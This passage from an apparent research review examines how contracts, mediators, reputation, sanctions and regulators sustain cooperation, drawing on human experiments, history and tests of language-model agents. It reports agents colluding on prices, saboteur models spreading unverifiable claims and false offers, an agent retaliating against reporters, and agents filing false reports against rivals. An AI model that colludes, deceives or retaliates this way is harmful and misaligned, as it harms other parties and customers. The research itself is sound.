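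A contract's terms can depend only on what its enforcer can verify. Suppose Birch should keep a reserve of chips in some months and release it in others, but nobody outside Birch can check which kind of month it is. The contract then has to set the same rule for every month, which will be wrong in some of them.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use the economics of *incomplete contracts* to generalise this problem. They group together situations that the rules cannot distinguish, and call a group *incontractible* if no single set of actions is best in every situation in it. They assume that, under any mechanism, there is some chance of a situation in such a group where the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. It follows that, under every mechanism, selfish agents can expect less than the best possible welfare.

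The proof is short because its assumption, that selfish agents will sometimes miss the best outcome, already contains most of the conclusion. The result's relevance depends on how often real contracts meet that assumption. Huang and colleagues consider complete contracts unrealistic, but accept that their result fails if a contract can cover every contingency or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Selfish agents may also fall only slightly short of the best outcome, and better monitoring could narrow the gap by letting the rules distinguish more situations.

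In their main example, two firms' AI agents work together on a software project. A contract can penalise an agent for contributing nothing, but not for low effort, because low effort can't be distinguished from high effort. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both work hard and 1 if both do the minimum, and if only one works hard, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so both agents will keep to the contract and do the minimum.

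Agents that care about each other's payoffs can do better. Huang and colleagues model such an agent as maximising its own payoff plus *λ* times everyone's total payoff. If its partner works hard, the agent scores 2 + 4*λ* for working hard and 3 + 3*λ* for doing the minimum. Working hard is at least as good if *λ* is 1 or more, whatever the partner does, so each agent has to care about the other's payoff at least half as much as its own. In tests with hidden effort and enforced contracts, language models told to maximise the group's payoff came close to full efficiency, while selfish ones fell far short.

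The result supports giving agents some shared values as well as rules, at least where the last part of the gap matters. Enforcement is still necessary, because an agent that works hard for a selfish partner gets 0 while the partner gets 3, and Huang and colleagues warn that one defector can cause a collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code for evidence of concern for others before agreeing to work together. They also acknowledge that maximising a total can be unfair, as Ngo's example of Alice, Bob and the cakes showed.

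### Who restrains the enforcer

Each model with a central party takes something for granted about how that party behaves.

| Central party | What it does | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Chooses moves for agents that delegate | It follows its published plan |
| Contract enforcer | Collects the agreed payments | It collects them whenever they are due |
| Merchants' judge | Keeps records and rules on complaints | In the basic model, it is honest |
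| Classifying institution | Declares conduct wrongful or not | It has no interest in the outcome |

The definitions of the mediator and the contract assume that both behave well. Tewolde and colleagues describe a trusted third party that does not take part in the game. Cedar would not qualify, because it trades on the platform it runs. A mediator owned by Cedar could gain by exaggerating the figures for Cedar's agent while declaring honest ones for the others.

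Hadfield and Weingast's institution is under some pressure to be fair because it has no force of its own. If it starts to favour Alder, it will condemn too few of the wrongs done to Birch, and Birch will stop joining boycotts. Boycotts will then no longer deter wrongs against Alder either. An enforcer with its own police, or with control over AI agents that punish on command, does not face this pressure.

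Milgrom and colleagues relax their assumption that the judge is honest and let the judge threaten to ruin an honest trader's record unless the trader pays a bribe. They show that the system can survive some such threats, but they don't examine every form of bribery and extortion.

In the earlier example, a good record was worth 3.2, so the judge could extort at most 3.2 from one trader. As a rough calculation, suppose 50 traders each pay the judge 0.2 per round, and all of them would leave if they heard about the extortion. The judge would then lose 50 × 0.2 × 4 = 40 in future fees, so extorting one trader isn't worthwhile if the others find out. But extorting all 50 at once could bring in 160, which is more than the judge would lose.

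The fear of losing future fees therefore restrains the judge only if the bribes are small in total, the victims can warn others, and the traders can go elsewhere. Even then, the traders may fail to leave together, because each may prefer to stay on good terms with the judge while the others protest. If Cedar owns the only platform that sells a scarce chip, the other buyers may lose more by leaving than by paying whatever Cedar demands.

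## Evidence from human experiments and history

In the example of the ten buyers, nobody punished the cheat because each buyer preferred to leave it to someone else. Real people often punish anyway. Economists have studied this mostly with public goods games, where players contribute to a common pool.

### Punishment by peers

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2002. As Sigmund (2007) describes it, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six in which players could pay to fine one another. Contributions fell during the first six rounds, then rose quickly to almost the maximum once players could punish. They rose even when the experimenters formed new groups after every round, so that no two players met twice and only strangers would benefit if a punisher might reform a free-rider. Fehr and Gächter's earlier paper, *Cooperation and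 Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), reported that players punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) adapted the 2002 design. Each of four players has 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pool. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps everything and the others contribute everything, the free-rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

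Each token spent on punishment takes three from its target, so five tokens reduce the free-rider's 44 to 29, less than the 32 available from contributing. If three punishers split the cost, each pays less than two tokens. A player who punishes alone ends up with 19, while the second-order free-riders keep their 24.

*Mutual Monitoring in Teams* (Carpenter, Bowles and Gintis, 2006) found no less punishment of free-riders in larger teams, even though in theory each member has less reason to punish because they get a smaller share of the benefit from reforming a free-rider. Players also punished when it cost more than the group could gain, and in the final round, when it could no longer change anyone's behaviour. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people get some satisfaction from punishing wrongdoers, and that this satisfaction does not shrink as the team grows.

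Peer punishment works less well when its effects are unpredictable. In *The cost of noise* (2022), 320 people from 41 countries played in groups of four. In the control groups, each unit a player spent on punishment always took three units from the target. In the other groups, it took a random amount that still averaged three but ranged from zero to six in the noisiest version. Random punishment failed to sustain cooperation.

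*Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017) tested with 252 people whether requiring players to agree on a penalty would guard against mistakes. The requirement did not help when players had unreliable information about what the others had done.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

The players in these experiments could not choose whether to face punishment, but Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) gave 84 people that choice. In each of 30 rounds, members of 12-person groups chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Both communities played a public goods game, after which members of the one with sanctions could pay to reward or fine one another.

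| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average earnings, first round | 39 | 44 |
| Share of people, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution out of 20, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51 | 42 |

Sanctions were a net loss at first, because people paid for punishment before it had changed anyone's behaviour. A community that judged sanctions by the first few rounds would have abandoned them. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, so enforcement did not need everyone's help.

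Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The main results held in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw those who chose sanctions were not earning significantly more than those who didn't. Participants could choose only between peer sanctions and no sanctions, and Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest that future experiments should add a central enforcer as a third option.

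### Paying for a police force

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compares *peer punishment*, in which players fine one another directly, with *pool punishment*, in which they pay in advance for a common punisher. This punisher, which the experimenters called the "police", is close to a central enforcer.

Groups of five played for real money. In each round, a player could sit out and receive €0.40, or join the game and choose whether to put €0.50 into a pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.1 and divided it among those who had joined. Peer punishers saw who had contributed, then paid €0.50 for each free-rider they wanted to fine €1. Supporters of the police paid a €0.50 tax before they knew whether anyone would free-ride. Each free-rider then lost €1 for every taxpayer.

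Police are cheaper than peer punishment when offences are common. If two of the five players free-ride and the other three all punish, those three pay €3 in total to punish directly but only €1.50 in tax to fund the police. If one player free-rides, the other four pay €2 in total under either system. If nobody free-rides, peer punishment costs nothing, but the five players still pay €2.50 in tax.

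Eight groups could use both systems. During the first ten rounds, contributors who did not punish faced no penalty, and players rarely used either system. For the next 15 rounds, these second-order free-riders had to pay the same fines as free-riders. Most players then switched to the police. In the last ten rounds, a majority paid the tax 87.5% of the time, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

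The arrangement was stable because a player who left it while the others stayed would lose money. If all five players pay the tax, one who stops saves €0.50 but loses €4 in fines. The arrangement was also expensive, since full cooperation is worth €1.05 per player in each round without punishment but €0.55 after tax. In groups that had only the police, earnings fell by about a third once second-order free-riders also had to pay fines. Traulsen and colleagues note that players would have been better off abandoning the police for peer punishment.

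Central enforcement would not always have these costs, which Traulsen and colleagues chose to match a mathematical model. A police force that needed only a few taxpayers would waste less. The police in the experiment also could not be corrupted, because they were only a rule for calculating fines. The results are therefore evidence about the cost and stability of central enforcement, but not about its abuse.

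A human enforcer may have a reason to punish the innocent. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), one player received $20 and could keep it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had done. In the first experiment, which involved 950 people, some of the first players knew that the third would earn a bonus for punishing. Paying punishers undermined cooperation. One likely reason is that sharing the money gives little protection against someone who profits from punishing.

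### People who punish cooperators

Unpaid peers can abuse the power to punish too. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They defined *antisocial punishment* as fining someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred in every city, and in some, players fined generous contributors as heavily as free-riders.

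| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Players punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, so most of the variation came from antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

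Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had fined them, but a free-rider could guess it was a high contributor. Across the cities as a whole, people who had paid heavier fines in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Other players may have wanted to finish ahead of their group, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that courts and informal sanctions support each other. Where people trust the courts, they may feel less need for revenge, and peer punishment then does more good. The damage from antisocial punishment also gives states a reason to take over punishment from private individuals. But the findings are correlations,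 so they do not establish that better courts would make people punish more fairly.

### Merchants with and without courts

History offers a comparison between reputation and courts with much more at stake. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that the merchants kept agents honest mainly by sharing information about them and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member of the group.

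In Greif's model, merchants have a selfish reason to join the boycott. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 3, but a good reputation would bring in 4 from future work. The agent gains more by staying honest. After a known theft, the agent can expect future work only from the current employer, worth perhaps 1, and so gains more by stealing again. A merchant is therefore safer hiring an agent who still has a good reputation. This solves the second-order free-rider problem, but only as long as each merchant expects the others to avoid cheats too.

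The evidence comes largely from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. About 15% of their content concerns the conduct of other traders. One agent, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a merchant's pepper at a low price and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with the merchant, though the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with him in future.

Enforcement through reputation could also punish someone because of a rumour. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, and he complained that nobody would work with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concludes that he cleared his name but had little success in maintaining or extending his network. Accusers had reputations too, and when traders withheld money from an agent in Tunisia, the leader of the region's Jewish community reassured the agent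 that his accuser was known for false claims.

According to Greif, Genoese merchants in the twelfth century relied more than the Maghribis on courts and on each merchant's own power to dismiss an agent. The Genoese system could include outsiders more easily. An outsider had less to gain from a good name among the Maghribis, so hiring one was riskier. Only about 2% of the Maghribis' agents were Muslims. In Genoa, non-Genoese agents handled at least 18% of the total that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. The Maghribis also had few agents among European Jews, although they considered trade with Europe very profitable. A closed group could therefore enforce honesty cheaply, but it had to give up some profitable trade.

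Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), reject this account. They argue that none of the cases shows a coalition of traders existed, and that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

Greif replies that the Maghribis did use courts, but mostly for other purposes, and that some of the evidence against the theory rests on mistranslation. For example, the "court" where people discussed Abūn's case was a *majlis*, which means any gathering place. Greif, a party to this bitter dispute, also says in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that Edwards and Ogilvie called the law the main mechanism in 2008, but by 2012 considered the evidence too thin to judge its relative importance.

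Both sides agree that the Maghribis had courts as well as reputations, so their enforcement was not purely distributed. Even on Greif's account, the courts publicised cheating and helped to define it, so they resemble the judge in the law merchant model. The unresolved questions are how much the traders' collective response added and whether it made them different from the Genoese.

### Commons that users police themselves

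Villagers who share a pasture face a similar problem, since each gains by grazing more animals but too many animals ruin the grass. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures that their users had governed themselves, some for centuries. Many people had assumed that only private ownership or state control could prevent overuse. Carpenter and colleagues cite Ostrom's work as evidence that people can monitor one another effectively when they share the proceeds.

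Ostrom identified eight *design principles* that the lasting systems tended to have in common:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users may take is related to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users or answer to the users.
5. Penalties are *graduated*: they start low and increase for serious or repeated offences.
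6. Users have a cheap, local way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Larger systems have nested levels, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Good rules can make violations very easy to detect. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, so anyone could check for violations by counting cows. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. A fisher who took the wrong spot would soon meet the person whose turn it was.

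Törbel's official kept half of every fine, which resembles the arrangement that undermined cooperation in the experiment with paid punishers. But the official answered to the villagers and enforced a rule they could check for themselves. The punishers in the experiment faced neither constraint and could fine people regardless of what they had done.

Graduated penalties also limit the harm from mistakes. Suppose monitors wrongly accuse an honest user in 5% of seasons. If one accusation leads to expulsion, the user has a 36% chance of lasting 20 seasons. If the first two accusations bring small fines and the third brings expulsion, the chance is 92%. A small fine also shows other users that somebody is watching, so they have less reason to fear that they alone are keeping the rules.

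Nested levels of enforcement help a system grow without giving all the work to the centre. Around Valencia in Spain, the farmers on each irrigation canal chose their own officials, and the heads of the canals met every week as a water court. The farmers wrote the rules and did much of the monitoring. Local people could deal with ordinary breaches, while the court gave the final judgment in disputes.

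Each of Ostrom's cases involved between about 50 and 15,000 people who lived in one country and depended heavily on a shared resource. Many of them expected to remain neighbours for life. They were only partly independent, because they relied on a government that tolerated their rules. Conditions are much less favourable among strangers who can leave easily, or between powerful states.

### What may not carry over to AI agents

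Human enforcement relies on motives that AI agents may lack, as *Institutional AI* warns. They may also be indifferent to fines, and sanctions failed to deter an AI agent in at least one experiment. A bad reputation also matters less to an agent that can abandon its identity, unless something like a government-issued number gives it a lasting record.

Developers can also run many copies of one agent. Copies coordinate their answers more easily than people do, so they might agree more easily on whom to punish. However, they could all accuse the same innocent party.

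Tests by Huang and colleagues showed that an agent's willingness to cooperate can also change as soon as someone rewrites its prompt. Fining such an agent may achieve little unless whoever writes its instructions also bears the cost.

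## Experiments comparing enforcement mechanisms among AI agents

In theory, repeated meetings, reputations, mediators and contracts can keep selfish agents cooperating. Researchers have tested these mechanisms, along with regulators, courts and peer sanctions, on language models. Some worked far better than others. Contracts worked best in one study but did worse than unenforced trade in another.

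### Four mechanisms in four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. Under most mechanisms, every combination of models played each game three times. They instructed each model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that models would not simply repeat training data about a famous game.

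The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a price-setting game between two sellers, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Under repetition, the same agents played each other repeatedly. Under reputation, agents were randomly paired and could see what each partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller record also covered those partners' own partners. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the software implemented the winning design.

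In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Price-setting | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
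| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an enforcement mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. Repeating the game worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but in the other two games GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

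The price-setting game makes up a quarter of each average score, and cooperation in that game means colluding against customers, so a high average can partly reflect successful price-fixing.

Contracts beat mediation mainly because the weaker models handled them better. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". Players accepted the winning contract more readily, and the best action was easy to see once it was in force.

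Contracts also moved points from some players to others, so the average across players can look good even when one player does badly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64, more than the 1.5 it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

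### Selection among models

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. The simulation began with equal shares of all six models, and over 1,000 steps, those that scored above average gained share from the rest. Cooperation fell almost to nothing without a mechanism, but rose almost to its maximum with repetition, mediation or contracts.

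The direction depends on which behaviour earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism, defecting always earns one unit more than cooperating, so the share of defectors grows. With the mediator described earlier, if a share *p* of the agents always delegate and the rest defect, a delegating agent averages 1 + *p* and a defector gets 1. Delegating earns more as long as any other agent delegates, and its advantage grows as more agents do so.

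Contracts have a similar effect because they penalize defection. Repetition requires more cooperators at the start. By the earlier calculation, agents that cooperate until someone cheats them must initially make up more than a quarter of the population.

In the tests, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 under mediation while both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85, so GPT-4o's share of the population fell. The models that came to dominate cooperated with one another almost every time. The mix of models had changed, though no individual model had learned to behave better.

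This makes the three mechanisms seem more robust than the first averages suggest, at least against the six models in the test. A developer could still train a new model to exploit a mechanism, and the simulation cannot introduce new models. Selection also favoured collusion. In the price-setting game, all three mechanisms led the final population to set the highest price.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

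Oddly, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers that had no record. If a partner had defected, they defected between 80% and 100% of the time.

The fuller record lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though in theory it should help by letting agents tell a punishment from an offence. With the simple record, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.54 to 0.32, although more expected rounds should make a good reputation more valuable.

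Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), got much better results from reputation. Their system, RepuNet, connects 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent describes and scores its partner, then decides whether to gossip about it and whether to stay linked to it. In one scenario, the agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that benefited everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. Over five runs, 85% joined with RepuNet and 19% without it.

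Ng and Shen attribute the rise in participation to letting agents cut their links to defectors. But when Ren and colleagues removed only the reputations, 29% of the agents joined, so cutting links cannot explain most of the rise by itself. Removing only the gossip left participation at 81%. They did not test reputations with fixed links, so it is unclear how much the freedom to leave a partner added.

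The freedom to refuse a partner may still help explain why reputation did better in RepuNet. In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, an agent could not refuse a partner and could punish a cheat only by defecting, which then went on its own record. A RepuNet agent can refuse a partner without harming its own reputation. The populations also differed, since some RepuNet agents began with instructions to put the group first.

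Selfish agents can also respond to reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* presents ALIGN, a framework in which agents publicly praise or criticise one another's conduct, and reports that this gossip raised cooperation among self-interested agents without changing their rewards. A verbal judgment may be easier for a language model to use than a list of past moves, but it is also easier to fake. The paper calls for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

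### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements in a simulated market with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent made one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from every unit of the other two goods that it consumed, so it had to trade. An agent that was offered a swap could accept, refuse, or take the goods and send nothing back.

The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, programs that always cheated joined in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The totals below are the average earnings per honest agent.

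| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | Total over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring of trade links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Top-down regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

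With communication only, agents could still remember how each partner had behaved and warn others in public. The baseline for judging the other arrangements therefore already included repeated interaction and an informal kind of reputation. The market held up well under these conditions, with honest agents earning only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, even though nearly half the traders were cheats by then.

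Mediation made some trades safe. If both parties delegated a swap to the mediator, it exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58% of trades and paid no fee. Rewiring let agents drop bad partners and ask for new ones. The regulator was a program that checked for cheating, low production and too little trade, and responded with warnings, then rising fines, and finally a three-round suspension.

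The regulator produced less wealth than mediation but spread it more evenly. The *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one agent gets everything. It was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under the regulator. Suppose that in each market, half the agents earned one amount and the other half earned a smaller amount. Given these coefficients and the total wealth in each market, the poorer half would earn about 870 under mediation and 1,110 under the regulator. The poorer agents could then prefer the regulator, even though average earnings are 17% lower under it.

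Peer sanctions performed worst. An agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another, and Ng and Shen conclude that agents left the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished, the result should have been close to the baseline, and it was already far below that in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Punishment could explain the whole gap only if the 18 agents had fined one another about 12 times per round. The agents may also have traded less, or the run may have been unlucky.

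The complaints court was also far behind from the start. Filing a complaint cost 1. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3, while a false or invalid complaint brought a further fine of 2. A victim could therefore gain 2 or lose 3, and according to Ng and Shen, few used the court.

### How far to trust the market results

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in the ranking mean little. In a second part of the study, they replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with language models instructed to sabotage it. With the first and crudest instructions, honest agents' earnings rose by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs added trading activity, but if the rise was due to chance, chance could also explain mediation's 15% lead over rewiring.

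The most effective of six attacks lowered honest agents' earnings by 13%. The saboteurs mentioned real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent tempting offers they never meant to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. But agents that still trusted each other could use the mediator, and the market survived. Ng and Shen did not test the other arrangements against this attack, so some of those might have withstood it too.

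The prompts may have helped mediation too. When agents had to design a mediator, the instructions illustrated the format with a sound design, which completed the trade if both parties delegated and cancelled it if only one did. The prompt also told them that "Delegation is your strongest tool against defection." The result shows that agents can use a good mediator when someone explains it to them, but it is weaker evidence that they would find one on their own.

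### Why contracts succeeded in one study and failed in the other

In the simple games, one contract covered the whole game, and one good proposal was enough because all the players voted on it. Without a contract, nearly everyone defected, so signing brought a large benefit for little effort.

Traders in the market had to negotiate a new contract for every swap. They created 4,817 contracts, but their counterparties refused 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. The parties broke 21% of the 3,330 contracts that reached the point of delivery. The market completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication only.

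Most of those trades would have gone well without a contract. Suppose an agent gains 2 from an honest swap of one unit and loses the 1 it spent on production if cheated. If a share *q* of partners cheat, an unprotected swap is worth 2 − 3*q* on average. A contract that guaranteed delivery but reached that stage only 69% of the time, as in the market, would be worth 1.38 on average, so it would beat an unprotected swap only if more than about 21% of partners cheated. An agent that remembers its partners can usually keep its risk below that.

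The penalty for breach was also fixed at 6, twice the value of one unit, so an agent that could keep four units and swap them elsewhere for goods worth 12 would still gain by breaking the contract. In the simple games, by contrast, contracts could set payments to suit the payoffs. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation each player's best choice whatever the others did.

The two results are therefore compatible. Contracts are most useful between strangers who would otherwise cheat. Regular partners benefit least because they have little reason to fear being cheated, and making each agreement takes time and causes them to miss deals.

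### Groups with and without peer sanctions

In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people gradually moved to a community with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with language models. In each of 15 rounds, each of seven agents chose between a group with peer sanctions and one without, then could contribute up to 20 tokens to its group's pool. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

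| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

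Llama agents contributed as much as people did, but they rewarded one another and hardly ever punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. A group that already cooperates can therefore use rewards without losing tokens overall. Llama's groups had no determined free-riders, so we can infer little about how they would treat one.

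With medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only about half its tokens. With high reasoning, it punished more and earned 37 tokens per round in a single run, less than the 40 it would have had if everyone had contributed nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models built for reasoning cooperate less than traditional ones. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models defected even without reasoning, which blurs this contrast. They suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. The two studies also differed in their instructions, as Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal.

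*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding peer punishment to a public goods game slightly lowered contributions and did not increase cooperation in models of any size. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so language models may be less prone to the revenge that Herrmann and colleagues observed in people.

### Penalties and prevention in a simulated town

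Fines can fail even when the evidence is good. For *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin built a simulated town where agents running on the Grok model could talk, work and vote, but also steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In some runs, the software blocked these crimes. In others, agents could report a crime afterwards, and the offender faced a sanction.

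Under the strictest rules, the software blocked all 341 attempted crimes over 18 runs. When agents relied on reports and sanctions instead, 92% of reports were proven if there was a signed record of every action, compared with 42% if agents had only witnesses. There were also fewer crimes with the record in four of five paired comparisons.

But sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. One agent, whose prompt pushed it towards crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Offenders also took revenge on agents that had reported them.

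The finding depends heavily on that one agent and on one family of models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the system they tested, although they preregistered their plans and published all their runs. The result is consistent with the market study, where a mediator that made cheating impossible did better than fines. Both environments suited prevention, because software can recognise a theft or a failed delivery more easily than a false statement of need.

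### Who does each job

The mechanisms divide the work of enforcement in different ways. "Software" in this table means a program that the experimenters control.

| Mechanism | Writing the rules | Detecting breaches | Judging them | Carrying out the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Each agent sets its own policy | Partners | Partners | Partners |
| Reputation | Each agent sets its own standards | Software or other agents keep records | Each agent | Each agent |
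| Rewiring | Each agent sets its own standards | Partners, with scores from software | Each agent | Each agent cuts its own links |
| Peer sanctions | Experimenters set the cost and size of fines | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Complaints court | Experimenters | Victims | Software | Software |
| Contracts | Agents | Software | Software | Software |
| Mediation | Agents | Unnecessary if all delegate | Unnecessary if all delegate | Software acts for those that delegate |
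| Regulator | Experimenters | Software | Software | Software |

The ranking of mechanisms in the market does not follow their degree of centralisation. The fully centralised regulator came third. Rewiring and peer sanctions both left decisions to individual agents, but rewiring came second and peer sanctions came last. An agent that cuts a link protects itself, so it has a reason to act, whereas fining a cheat mostly benefits others.

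The winning mediator is central when it carries out a trade, because one program acts for both sides. But agents proposed its rules, voted on them, and decided for each trade whether to use it. It has no power over an agent that chooses not to use it, which makes it easier to accept than a regulator but less useful against an agent that can do harm without anyone's consent.

Another risk of letting agents write the rules is that they will leave out penalties. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an outside optimisation program developed. The groups were reluctant to adopt sanctions against their own members, while the program converged on punishment. Agents may be less reluctant to adopt a mediator or a contract, because they choose it to protect themselves.

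As in the game-theoretic models, the central parties in these experiments were honest by design. The experimenters' software showed agents the true history, counted their votes, moved the goods and collected the payments. Ng and Shen's saboteurs could lie to other traders, but they could not alter the ledger or bribe the mediator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, however, varied the central host's honesty in one study and found that the host prevented crime only when it was honest.

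## Experiments in which accusers or enforcers cheat

In most of the experiments so far, honest software decided who had broken a rule. Real arrangements may lack an honest judge, because agents that report one another can lie and a platform owner like Cedar has a reason to favour its own agents. Ye and Steinhardt studied agents that file false reports against competitors, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied a host that cheats for its own side.

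### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt built three settings in which agents compete for 15 rounds:

- **Marketing:** Each agent advertises a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best.
- **Chatbots:** Agents meet in pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- **Fishing:** Agents take fish from one lake. The stock regrows, but the fishery closes for good if they take too many.

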